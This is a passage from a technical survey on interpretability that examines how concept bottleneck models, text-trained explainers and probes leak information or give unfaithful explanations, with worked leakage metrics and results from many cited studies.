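With a threshold of 0.5, the score always classifies $c_1$ correctly, but it also reveals the label. A label predictor can ignore $c_2$, output 1 whenever this score is above 0.2, and always be correct. A user who saw a score of 0.3 would take it for slight doubt about $c_1$, when it means that $c_2$ is true.

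Now suppose an expert confirms that $c_1$ is false in the second case and sets its score to 0. The expert agrees with the model about $c_1$, but the prediction changes from 1 to 0 and becomes wrong, because the edit erased the hidden information about $c_2$.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found evidence of this in trained models. The models graded arthritis from knee X-rays, for which radiologists had recorded ten concepts. They compared joint models that had only one concept in the bottleneck with predictors that received the true value of the same concept. Depending on the concept, the root mean square error on the grading scale was between 0.59 and 0.80 for the predictors and between 0.44 and 0.50 for the joint models. For one concept, the error fell from 0.80 with the true value to 0.44 with the joint model's score, almost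 as low as the 0.42 that the joint model reached with all ten concepts. A score can predict the grade better than its own concept does only if it contains other information about the grade.

They also drew heat maps for the birds, showing which image regions affected each concept score. The score for wing pattern depended on the whole bird, and the score for leg colour did not depend on the leg. This happened under independent training too. Margeloiu and colleagues caution that heat maps may be poorly suited to these models. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports similar maps. It adds that a model can predict a feature of a body part, such as a bill shorter than the head, without seeing that part.

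The labelling of the bird data probably contributes to this. Koh and colleagues cleaned up noisy annotations by majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data are labelled as having black wings, all crows are. The species then determines every concept label, so a network can get the concepts right just by recognising the species. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) compared class-level and image-level concept labels on chest X-rays. When all images of a class shared the same labels, the model used much the same regions for every concept. When each image had its own labels, the model used clearly different regions for different concepts, though some were still outside the correct area.

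### Leakage without joint training

Margeloiu and colleagues mainly blamed joint training and suggested that independent training might be the only scheme that works as intended. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that sequential training also leaks, even though its concept predictor never sees the label.

In one experiment, a model had to tell odd from even handwritten digits using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", but the data contained no 4s or 5s. Both concepts were therefore false for every image, and a predictor given their true values could only guess. The sequential model still reached 69% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The score for "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and this distance varies even among images that are clearly not 4s. The two concepts'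 scores correlated with the main direction of variation in the images (−0.72 and −0.67), and that direction alone separated odd from even digits 86% of the time.

If a developer had fitted this bottleneck to another odd-or-even classifier, the bottleneck and the classifier would probably have agreed far more often than chance. The developer might then have concluded that the classifier looks for 4s and 5s, even though the dataset contains neither.

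Meaningless concepts can work even better. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random planes through the space of pixel values and defined each concept by which side of a plane an image fell on. They used the concepts to predict whether a digit was even, with images of only 0, 1, 6 and 7. With one random concept, soft scores gave 59% accuracy and hard values (simply 0 or 1) gave 56%. With 100 concepts, soft scores reached 92% and hard values 78%. Replacing soft scores with hard ones thus removes much of the information but not all of it. The hard values carried nothing beyond the concepts, which had no meaning. Good predictions from hard concepts are therefore weak evidence that the concepts are the right ones, particularly when there are many.

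Another experiment left out a concept that the task needed. There were three independent yes/no concepts, and the label was 1 if at least two were true. Knowing only the first two allows at most 75% accuracy. They agree half the time, which determines the label, and otherwise the label depends on the third, which is equally likely to be true or false. A joint model with scores for only the first two concepts exceeded 90%. Each score predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 would mean no information. Mahinpei and colleagues added an unlabelled score to capture the missing concept, but it did not reliably do so. A method that removes correlations between concepts also failed to stop the leakage, because uncorrelated variables can still share information.

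### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define leakage as the information that a score carries beyond what the true concept would. For label information they use the concepts-task leakage score, or CTL. With $U$ for entropy and $I$ for mutual information as before, the CTL of concept $i$ is

$$\text{CTL}_i = \frac{\max\big\{I(\hat c_i;y) - I(c_i;y),\ 0\big\}}{U(y)}.$$

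The subtraction matters because a useful concept should say something about the label. Only the excess counts as leakage.

In the invented example, the label is 1 in three cases out of four, so $U(y) = 0.811$ bits. If $c_1$ is true, the label is certain. If it is false, the label equals $c_2$, which leaves one full bit of uncertainty. On average 0.5 bits remain, and therefore

$$I(c_1;y) = 0.811 - 0.5 = 0.311 \text{ bits}.$$

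The score for $c_1$ fully determines the label, so $I(\hat c_1;y) = 0.811$ and

$$\text{CTL}_1 = \frac{0.811 - 0.311}{0.811} = 0.616.$$

This is the highest possible value for that concept. A score could only reach 1 if the true concept were unrelated to the label.

The interconcept leakage score, or ICL, compares two different concepts $i$ and $j$:

$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i;\hat c_j)}{\sqrt{U(\hat c_i)\,U(\hat c_j)}} - \frac{I(c_i;c_j)}{\sqrt{U(c_i)\,U(c_j)}}\right).$$

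Suppose the model scores $c_2$ in the same way as $c_1$, with 0.9 when $c_2$ is true, 0.3 when only the other concept is true and 0.1 when neither is. Each score then has an entropy of 1.5 bits. The pair of scores has four equally likely combinations, so its entropy is 2 bits, and the scores share 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 1 bit of information. The true concepts share none, so the ICL is 1/1.5 = 0.67.

Parisini and colleagues checked both measures against the effect of correcting the concepts. They took the accuracy of a label predictor trained on the true concepts and subtracted the accuracy of the full model after replacing all its concept scores with the true values. A large gap means that the full model's label predictor relied on information that the true concepts don't contain.

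Ordinary accuracy can fail to show this at all. Two of their models, trained on images of simple 3D shapes, predicted every concept and label correctly. One had no gap, but the other, trained with a tenth of the weight on the concepts, had a gap of 67 percentage points and higher CTL and ICL.

Across eight datasets, the correlation with this gap ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for CTL and from 0.41 to 0.86 for ICL. For an older measure, which trains small networks to recover one concept from another's score, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. CTL's correlation was lowest on photographs of skin lesions, where CTL accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the gap. The models in each comparison also differed in $\lambda$, which affects both leakage and the response to corrections, so the correlations don't show how well CTL would rank models trained with the same settings.

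### What causes leakage

Parisini and colleagues varied one condition at a time to see what raised the two scores. The weight on the concepts, $\lambda$, had the clearest effect. Leakage fell as $\lambda$ rose, but levelled off above zero. When $\lambda$ exceeded about 10, the models sometimes failed to learn the task or began to leak more again.

Logits, which can be any real number, also leaked more than probabilities between 0 and 1, even with a high $\lambda$. A yes/no concept needs only one bit, so its score has spare capacity, which joint training uses to carry other information.

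A third cause, which may be the hardest to avoid in practice, is an incomplete set of concepts. Removing some concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts records. Training rewards the model for storing any clue about the spread in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrected the grade would also change that hidden clue.

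Finally, the label predictor may be too simple. Developers often choose a linear one so that people can read its weights, but a linear predictor can't represent every rule for combining concepts. The concept predictor can compensate by computing the combination itself and encoding the result in its scores, which can make the concepts harder to interpret. Linear predictors leaked more on non-linear tasks in 7 of 9 comparisons.

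### Concept embedding models

Concept embedding models, introduced in 2022, give each concept far more room. For concept $i$ they compute one vector for "present", $\hat c_i^{+}$, and one for "absent", $\hat c_i^{-}$, and mix them according to the predicted probability $\hat p_i$:

$$\hat c_i^{\,w} = \hat p_i\,\hat c_i^{+} + (1-\hat p_i)\,\hat c_i^{-}.$$

The label predictor receives the mixed vectors, but the training penalty for concept errors applies only to the probabilities. The vectors can therefore hold any amount of other information as long as the probabilities are correct.

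This is partly deliberate, since the designers wanted accurate predictions from incomplete concept sets. Parisini and colleagues found that the accuracy of these models rose with the amount of label information in the vectors and did not correlate with concept accuracy. Removing up to 90% of the bird concepts leaves accuracy almost unchanged, which suggests that the named concepts contribute little to it. A higher $\lambda$ did not help, since it made each vector more informative about the other concepts as well as its own.

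In these models, an improved prediction after a user corrects a concept is weaker evidence that the label predictor uses that concept. To correct a concept, the user selects the vector for its true state, and training includes random corrections of the same kind. The model can therefore learn to put more information about the label in whichever vector matches the truth. Selecting that vector then improves the prediction because of this extra information, whether or not the label predictor uses the concept itself. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage and found it in two of five datasets, including the bird photographs.

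### Low leakage in a model that bypasses its concepts

A model can also get a low leakage score because it doesn't use its concepts. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, built a test with images of two types of fictional robot, which differ in features such as head and foot shape. They compared an independently trained standard bottleneck, a concept embedding model, a probabilistic bottleneck (ProbCBM) and an energy-based one (ECBM).

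They also checked how the models use their scores. For robots whose predictions seemed likely to change, they "corrected" the concepts with the model's own scores, rounded to present or absent. Rounding leaves each concept's present-or-absent value unchanged, so a model that relied only on those values would keep its accuracy.

| Model | CTL | ICL | Change in accuracy with its own rounded answers |
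|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 points |
| Concept embedding | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 points |
| ProbCBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 points |
| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 points |

Until someone corrects a concept, ECBM predicts the label directly from its encoding of the image, so its concept scores play no part in the prediction. Anyone who read them as the reasons for the label would be wrong about every robot. The scores still contain almost no surplus information, so ECBM gets almost perfect results on both leakage measures. It loses accuracy in the last column because a correction makes it switch to predicting from the concepts.

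The standard model shows the opposite error. Its scores contain some extra information about the label, but rounding them doesn't make its predictions worse, so the label predictor evidently doesn't depend on that information. CTL and ICL measure what the scores contain, not what the prediction uses. The leakage figures come from a single training run, but ECBM's design explains its result regardless of the exact numbers.

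A score of 0.6 may reflect real uncertainty about a concept, and the rounding test removes that uncertainty along with any leaked information when it rounds the score to 1. The losses of 18 points are therefore not an exact measure of leakage.

### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is necessary, though most researchers treat it as a defect to remove. Real sets of concepts, including those written by foundation models, are nearly always incomplete, so the input contains information about the label that the concepts lack ($I(Y;X \mid C) > 0$). A bottleneck without leakage can't use this information and may be too inaccurate to be useful. On this view, what matters is where the extra information goes.

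Espinosa Zarlenga splits the representation of each concept, $\hat C_i$, into a part $\bar C_i$ that a correction overwrites and a residual $R_i$ that it leaves alone. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

$$I(Y;R \mid C) \approx I(Y;X \mid C),$$

$$I(Y;\bar C_i \mid R_i, \hat C_{-i}) \approx I(Y;C_i \mid C_{-i}),$$

where $R$ is all the residuals together and the subscript $-i$ means every concept except $i$. The first condition, sufficiency, requires the residuals to hold everything about the label that the concepts miss. The second, localisation, requires the information that a concept adds about the label to sit in the part that a correction changes. The scores in the OR example fail the second condition, because the information about $c_2$ sits in the very number that an expert would overwrite when correcting $c_1$.

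To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective, the label error after every concept has been set to its true value:

$$L_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\,y\big)\big].$$

If corrections leave the residuals intact and $f$ is flexible enough, the lowest value this term can reach for a given $g$ is

$$U(Y \mid C,R) = U(Y \mid C) - I(Y;R \mid C).$$

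The data determine $U(Y \mid C)$, so minimising the term means maximising the information in the residuals, which is sufficiency. Localisation has no such proof. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that reading a concept from the place where training supplies its true value is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

The main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. The leaky model had 500 unlabelled activations in addition to its 22 concept scores. It identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independent bottleneck, and predicted the concepts about as well (AUC of 0.937 against 0.939). Correcting its concepts raised its accuracy further. Without the new term, corrections barely changed the accuracy of the same design. Four more tasks showed the same pattern for models whose extra information survives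 a correction. When corrections overwrote that information, as in a joint bottleneck for animal photographs, accuracy fell as more concepts were corrected.

Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the weights that the label predictors placed on their inputs. For each species, the leaky model and the independent one shared an average of 4.31 of their five largest weights. Two independent models trained from different random starts shared 4.45, and a leaky model trained without the new term shared only 2.01 with the independent one.

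These results show that leakage doesn't always make a model unresponsive to corrections. Alignment leakage doesn't undermine the main experiment, because a correction there sets a single number to 0 or 1 and has no second vector to select. The model's response to corrections is direct evidence that the named concepts affect its output, so an explanation that claimed only that would be faithful.

They don't show that the concepts account for the predictions. The leaky model's lead of about 26 percentage points must come largely from information that its 22 concepts don't contain, and a user who sees only those concepts can't tell which predictions depend on it. Comparing the weights doesn't settle this, because many small weights can outweigh a few large ones. If five concepts each add 1 to a species' score and 500 unlabelled activations each add 0.05, the concepts contribute 5 and the activations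 25, even though the five largest weights all belong to concepts.

The definition of benign leakage also sets no limit on how much the residuals may contribute to the predictions. Suppose we add a single concept to an ordinary network, and the concept has nothing to do with the label. The network's activations contain everything the input reveals about the label, so the first condition is met. The concept adds nothing, and should add nothing, so the second is met as well. The leakage therefore counts as benign even though the concept explains none of the predictions.

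Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that users of a leaky model can't fully reconstruct its reasoning, but replies that the same is true of any bottleneck with incomplete concepts, leaky or not. This confuses explaining the label with explaining the prediction. Incomplete concepts can't fully explain why a bird belongs to a certain species, but if a bottleneck predicts from hard concept values alone, those values and the label predictor fully explain why the model predicted that species, even when it is wrong. Leakage makes this explanation less complete in return for accuracy. That may well be worthwhile, and Espinosa Zarlenga is right that a partial explanation can be useful, but readers need to know that it is partial.

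Extra information doesn't always make up for a missing concept, either. In the robot experiment, the label depended on whether the feet were pointy or flat, but the models were trained with a separate concept for each of six foot shapes. At test time, 40% of the robots had one of four new shapes that no concept covered. With every concept corrected, the standard bottleneck classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others. The three alternative designs could in principle have taken the missing information from the image, but even with perfect corrections none of them beat an ordinary network. Skirzyński and colleagues found that the concept embedding model's vectors did distinguish pointy from flat feet among the new shapes, since a classifier trained on the vectors for those robots was 99% accurate. Classifiers trained on the familiar shapes were only 30% to 90% accurate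 on the new ones. The model had encoded the missing concept, but in a form that its label predictor, which had also learned from the familiar shapes, could make little use of.

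## Captions, reports and machine-written concept labels

Human annotators supplied most of the concept names in the last section, and their work is expensive. Many pipelines instead take their words from existing text, or from models trained on such text. Developers can train an explainer to imitate the text, use the text to label concepts, or give the text to the explainer when it writes about a particular input.

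A model trained only on images can learn to recognise a species of bird by the red patch on its head, but it can't learn that people call the patch a "red crown" or that they mention it more often than the shape of the bill. An explainer trained on text has both pieces of information, so its explanation may reflect what people usually say about such birds more than what the model uses to recognise them.

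### Learning to explain from descriptions

*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) describes an early system that explained image classifications in sentences. A classifier predicted which of 200 species a photograph showed, with 84% accuracy. A second network received the classifier's image features and the predicted species, then wrote a reason, such as a long white neck and a red eye.

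The second network learned to write from five human descriptions of each photograph. The writers meant to describe the birds, not to explain how anyone identified them, and the classifier never saw the descriptions. The second network also received a vector for the predicted species, which was the average internal state of a language model over the training sentences about that species. The predicted species alone therefore gave the network a summary of what people had written about it.

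Training also rewarded the explainer when another network could identify the species from its sentence, which in effect rewarded label leakage. That network identified the species from 22% of human descriptions but from 59% of the explainer's sentences.

Hendricks and colleagues compared their full system with one version given only the species and another given only the image. They scored each with CIDEr, which measures how many distinctive phrases a sentence shares with human descriptions of the same photograph. The full system scored 56.7, the species-only version 43.8 and the image-only version 42.0. The species-only version scored slightly higher than the image-only version even though it produced the same sentence for every bird of a species. Agreement with human text is therefore weak evidence that an explainer used the image, and even weaker evidence that it described the classifier.

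The full system did use the image to some extent. It mentioned a red spot for a downy woodpecker that had one and omitted it for another that didn't, whereas the species-only version mentioned it for both. But when the researchers gave the explainer a picture of a cliff swallow labelled as a painted bunting, a very colourful bird, its description included colours that were not in the picture.

Hendricks and colleagues distinguished "introspection", which explains how a model reaches its output, from "justification", which says why the output fits the visible evidence. They aimed for justification and did not claim to describe how the classifier works. But a reader who sees "This is a western grebe because…" may well take it for introspection.

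In *Grounding Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018) tried to stop explanations from mentioning attributes that are typical of a species but absent from the photograph. Their system samples 100 candidate sentences and splits them into phrases such as "red beak". One network finds the image region that best matches each phrase, and another, the phrase-critic, scores how well the whole sentence fits the image. They trained the critic on pairs of sentences, one correct and one with an altered attribute. In a test on 2,000 images, crowdworkers found every phrase correct in 52% of the original system's sentences and in 62% of those the critic selected.

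The critic makes the sentences more accurate about the bird, but it doesn't examine the classifier, so a sentence can mention a red beak that is in the picture but played no part in the prediction. The system's contrastive explanations have the same problem. To explain why a crested auklet is not a red-faced cormorant, the system takes phrases that describe a similar-looking cormorant and picks the one that fits the auklet worst. It then reports that the auklet lacks a long flat bill, whether or not the bill affected the prediction.

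More recent explainers often use the classifier's internal state. *CAuSE* (2025) generates each explanation from a hidden state of the classifier and argues that this makes the explanation more faithful than one from a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) prompted to explain the same prediction. Access to internal states doesn't guarantee faithfulness, since the 2016 explainer had the classifier's features and still named the wrong colours.

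Developers often train recommender systems with customers' reviews as targets, so that a model learns to predict how a user will rate a product and to write the review that the user would write. They then present the generated review as the reason for the predicted rating. If one network learns both tasks, the reviews also shape the weights it uses for ratings, so what it learned from them is not strictly outside information. Sani, Meskin and colleagues (2025) object in *FIRE* that this practice confuses a user's opinion with the system's reasoning. For example, a guest may praise a hotel's pool when the system recommended the hotel for its price.

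Xie, McAuley and Majumder (2022), in *On Faithfulness and Coherence of Language Explanations for Recommendation Systems*, tested four such review-writing models. They took reviews with four or five stars, used another model to rewrite them as negative, and measured how often each review-writing model assigned the original a higher probability than the rewrite. Guessing would give 50%. Over three datasets, eight of the twelve scores lay between 43% and 60%, and the others ranged from 15% to 70%. The generated reviews usually matched the predicted rating in tone, but these scores suggest that the link is fragile.

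The test could mislead because an automatic rewrite may use more common phrases than a real review, which would make the rewrite more probable whatever its sentiment. The test can expose some unfaithful explanations, but it doesn't check whether a feature named in the review affected the rating, so a model could pass and still name the wrong reasons.

These explainers are not even reliable about the reviews they imitate. *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* (Kabongo and Guigue, 2025) compared six of them with users' actual reviews. The explanations scored 0.81 to 0.90 on BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning and usually has a maximum of 1. But when a language model checked the explanations' statements against the reviews, average precision, the share of statements the reviews supported, was only 4% to 33%, depending on the explainer and the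 product category.

### Concept labels from CLIP and language models

Text can also replace the annotators of a concept bottleneck. CLIP is a pair of networks trained on images and their captions. One turns an image $x$ into a vector $E_X(x)$, the other turns a text $t$ into a vector $E_T(t)$, and training brings matching pairs close together. A developer can write a concept in words, $t_j$, and use the similarity as its score:

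$$c_j = \cos\big(E_X(x),\,E_T(t_j)\big).$$

Other pipelines use a vision-language model to label whether each concept is present. The list of concepts is often also written by a language model, and may include some that are irrelevant or not visible in a photograph.

Whether these labels are outside information depends on the design. If a bottleneck takes CLIP's image vectors as its input, CLIP is part of the explained model and its scores feed into the prediction. If CLIP labels concepts for a separate network trained only on images, the names are information that network never had. In either design, a high score may reflect the whole scene instead of the named attribute. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) shows a photograph of a belted kingfisher for which "orange streaks" was among the most active concepts, although the bird had none. Wang and Paschke suggest the cause is CLIP's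 training, which matches whole images to whole captions.

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared machine labels with human ones on three datasets. The first contains computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, where the task is to spot a red pill-shaped object. The second contains photographs of celebrities labelled with 39 attributes, from which the model predicts the person's recorded gender. The third is the bird dataset with its 112 concepts.

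The quality of the machine labels varied widely. On the bird images, the object detector Grounding DINO had a precision of 97% (the share of its positive labels that were right) and a recall of 90% (the share of true concepts it found). CLIP had a precision of 53% and a recall of 58%. On the simple shapes, no labeller had a precision above 32%, perhaps because computer-generated scenes differ so much from the photographs these models were trained on.

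To measure leakage, Debole and colleagues rank the $k$ concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. For each $\ell$ from 1 to $k$, they train one simple classifier to predict the label from the true values of the first $\ell$ concepts and another to predict it from the model's scores for them. They compare the two by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1:

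$$\text{gap}_\ell = F_1^{\text{scores}}(\ell) - F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell).$$

Concepts that say little about the label should not predict it well, so a positive gap means that the scores contain something extra. The LEAK score averages the positive gaps and divides by the room that the true values left for improvement:

$$\text{LEAK} = \frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max(\text{gap}_\ell,\,0), \qquad Z = 1-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell).$$

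Suppose the true values of three concepts give F1 scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and the model's scores give 0.8, 0.85 and 0.85. The gaps are 0.3, 0.25 and −0.05, and the last counts as zero. The F1 scores from the true values average 0.667, so $Z = 0.333$ and LEAK is 0.55/(3 × 0.333) = 0.55.

The table shows results for bottlenecks trained on labels from four sources. LLaVA, a vision-language model, answered yes or no for each concept.

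| Dataset | Source of labels | F1 on the task | Concept AUC | LEAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Human or exact | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Shapes | CLIP | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Shapes | Grounding DINO | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Shapes | LLaVA | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Faces | Human | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Faces | CLIP | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Faces | Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Faces | LLaVA | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
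| Birds | Human | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Birds | CLIP | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Birds | Grounding DINO | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| Birds | LLaVA | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 |

An ordinary AUC of 0.31 would mean the scores ranked images worse than chance. It would be strange for so many models to do this, so the AUC column is safer to use for comparing models than as an absolute measure. The models also differ in ways other than their labels, such as how strongly training pushes them to use few concepts.

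Task results don't show how accurate the concepts are. On the shapes, the bottleneck trained on CLIP's labels found the red pill almost as reliably as the one trained on correct labels, although its concepts were far less accurate. On the faces, all three models trained on machine labels matched or beat the one trained on human labels. A user who read their concept scores as reasons would often have got a wrong description of the face with a correct prediction.

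The bird results show that LEAK can be low even when the concepts are poor. The CLIP-labelled model did about as well on the task as the human-labelled one, but its concepts were much worse and its LEAK was only 0.01. LEAK counts only the information that the scores add to the true concepts, and the true concepts are already enough to identify the species. Scores with the wrong names can therefore identify it equally well without raising LEAK. A low LEAK is reassuring only if the concepts are also accurate.

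Debole and colleagues used fairly small labellers and note that larger ones might do better. More accurate labels would correct many of the names but might not stop leakage, since even the model trained on human labels had a LEAK of 0.41 on the faces.

### High accuracy with irrelevant concepts

Wang and Paschke tested how much a CLIP bottleneck's accuracy depends on its concept names by replacing the concepts with random phrases from an English dictionary. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, the bottleneck reached about 90% accuracy with only 64 random phrases. A linear classifier trained directly on CLIP's image vectors, with no concepts, reached 94.6%.

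Linear algebra explains why this works. Let $z$ be an image vector with $d$ numbers, and let the rows of $C$ be the vectors of $R$ concepts. A flat bottleneck, which sends all its concept scores to one linear layer, computes the scores $zC^\top$ and then the class scores $zC^\top W$, where training sets the weights $W$. Now take any linear classifier on the image vectors, with weights $A$. If $C$ contains $d$ independent directions, the bottleneck can choose

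$$W = C\,(C^\top C)^{-1}A, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad zC^\top W = zA.$$

It then makes exactly the same predictions as the classifier without concepts. This derivation doesn't depend on what the concepts mean. CLIP's vectors here have 512 numbers, so 512 independent phrases would be enough to copy any linear classifier. Separating ten classes takes far fewer directions, which is why 64 phrases did so well.

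Wang and Paschke compared random phrases with an equal number of concepts that a language model had written for the classes. They also tested their own design, which arranges the classes in a tree. At each fork, the model uses a separate small set of concepts to choose a branch, so a prediction depends only on the concepts along its path. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Concepts | Flat, random | Flat, relevant | Tree, random | Tree, relevant |
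|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.2 | 90.9 | 76.5 | 91.6 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 200 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 62.0 | 72.3 |
| UCF-101 (human actions) | 202 | 79.2 | 84.6 | 72.8 | 84.6 |
| Birds | 400 | 52.2 | 65.1 | 47.1 | 65.7 |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 400 | 68.8 | 69.9 | 64.9 | 70.8 |

On CIFAR-10, the flat bottleneck reached 90.9% accuracy with relevant concepts, less than two points more than with random dictionary phrases, so its accuracy is weak evidence for a concept explanation. Relevance mattered more for the birds, but random phrases still gave 80% of the accuracy of relevant ones. Mahinpei and colleagues had already shown the same effect using random planes to define concepts on raw pixels.

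If a model is nearly as accurate with random concepts as with relevant ones, accuracy can't show whether it uses the relevant concepts' meaning. When a bottleneck is fitted to imitate another classifier, its rate of agreement with that classifier should likewise be compared with the rate achieved using the same number of random concepts.

The relevance of the concepts matters more in a tree model, because each branch has too few concepts to copy an arbitrary classifier. On CIFAR-10, a prediction used about 7 concepts instead of 57. Random phrases still gave 76.5% accuracy, though, compared with 10% for guessing. A larger gap between relevant and random phrases also doesn't show whether any individual concept name is correct. The kingfisher with "orange streaks" came from a tree model, so the model's concepts can be useful as a set even when some of them are false of the image.

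### Text read while explaining

An explainer may also use text about the particular input, such as a radiologist's report on the X-ray that a classifier has scored. The report may mention the patient's symptoms or earlier scans, which an image-only classifier never receives. It may also describe a finding that is visible in the image but that the classifier didn't use.

Xie and colleagues gave one recommender a single word from the user's actual review. The system could not have known this word when making a recommendation, because the user wrote the review afterwards. With the word, the share of generated texts that entailed the real review rose from 4–8% to 24–28%, depending on the dataset. The score on the sentiment test rose by five or six points on two datasets but fell from 60% to 19% on the third. The word therefore made the text more like the user's review, but not consistently more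 faithful.

Medical imaging offers a way to measure how much of the correct answer an accompanying text reveals. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (Nataraj, Das and colleagues, 2026) studied models that outline diseased areas in an image with the help of a short caption. The model itself receives the caption, so the caption isn't outside information in the sense used so far, and an explanation that said "the model relied on the caption" could be perfectly faithful. The problem is that the caption contains part of the correct answer.

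A typical caption for a colonoscopy image describes "one small pink circle polyp". Software chose the word "small" by measuring the polyp's correct outline, and the same outline was later used to grade the model. "Small" meant that the polyp covered less than 8% of the image, "medium" meant 8% to 30%, and "large" meant more. Human annotators wrote the captions for chest X-rays, listing the affected lung zones and checking them against the outlines.

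Nataraj and colleagues first measured the leak without running an outlining model. They trained a simple regression to predict the logarithm of the diseased area from the words of the caption, and tested it on captions it had not seen. With $a_i$ for the true value, $\hat a_i$ for the prediction and $\bar a$ for the average, the caption-only score is

$$R^2_{\text{cap}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}.$$

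A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. The captions scored between 0.54 and 0.77 on six of seven test sets. When shuffled among the images, they scored 0 or less.

Editing the captions showed that the models used this information. On the colonoscopy images, a caption reduced to its size word kept 84% to 98% of the full caption's improvement over an empty one. Deleting only the size word lost 52% to 77% of that improvement. Calling the polyp a "rock" made almost no difference. A model retrained on captions without size words no longer responded to those words. It also outlined polyps better from the image alone than a model trained on the full captions did.

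The caption-only score can miss a leak. It was only 0.24 on the seventh test set, because 58 of the 60 captions contained the word "small" and so could not be used to tell one polyp from another. The model still depended on that word, which alone recovered 86% of the caption's benefit.

To apply the same test to an explainer that reads a report, we can give it the report with a blank image and a record of the classifier's run on a different image, then count how many of its claims stay the same. In the invented X-ray example, all of them would, because the explainer only copies the report.

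An explainer can have a high count and still describe the classifier accurately. If the classifier responded to opacity, an accurate explanation would agree with the radiologist's report, and the report alone could predict it. The test with conditional information can distinguish this case from a misdescription by editing the report to say "no opacity", keeping the image and the classifier's run fixed, and checking whether the stated reason changes.

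## Probes, feature descriptions and attributions built on outside data

Some explainers depend on a whole dataset rather than on a caption or report for one input. Probes are trained on human labels, the names of a network's internal features come from collections of example texts, and Shapley values need background data to fill in features treated as unknown. The dataset is easy to forget once the explainer is in use, but the resulting explanation can describe the dataset more than the model.

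### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations. To find out whether a language model represents parts of speech, for example, they run it on sentences in which people have tagged every word as a noun, a verb and so on. They train the probe to predict each word's tag from the model's activations at that word. If the probe does well on new sentences, they usually conclude that the model encodes parts of speech.

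A probe trained on part-of-speech tags may score well because of the tags, which the model never saw. Many English words nearly always have the same tag, so a probe that can identify each word from the activations can memorise its usual tag and score well even if the model has learned no grammar. Powerful probes are especially prone to this. Pimentel and colleagues proved that the activations contain all the information in the sentence, so a flexible enough probe can learn from them whatever it could learn from the text.

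Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the 45 real tags, and kept it the same in every sentence. A probe can predict these random tags only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. The table gives results in per cent for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

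| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe beat the linear one by only 0.1 points on the real tags but by 21.6 on the random ones. The larger probe's high accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence about ELMo's grammar. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units helped, but dropout, the most popular way to limit such probes, didn't.

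Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can read a word's identity more easily from the first layer, which would help them memorise tags.

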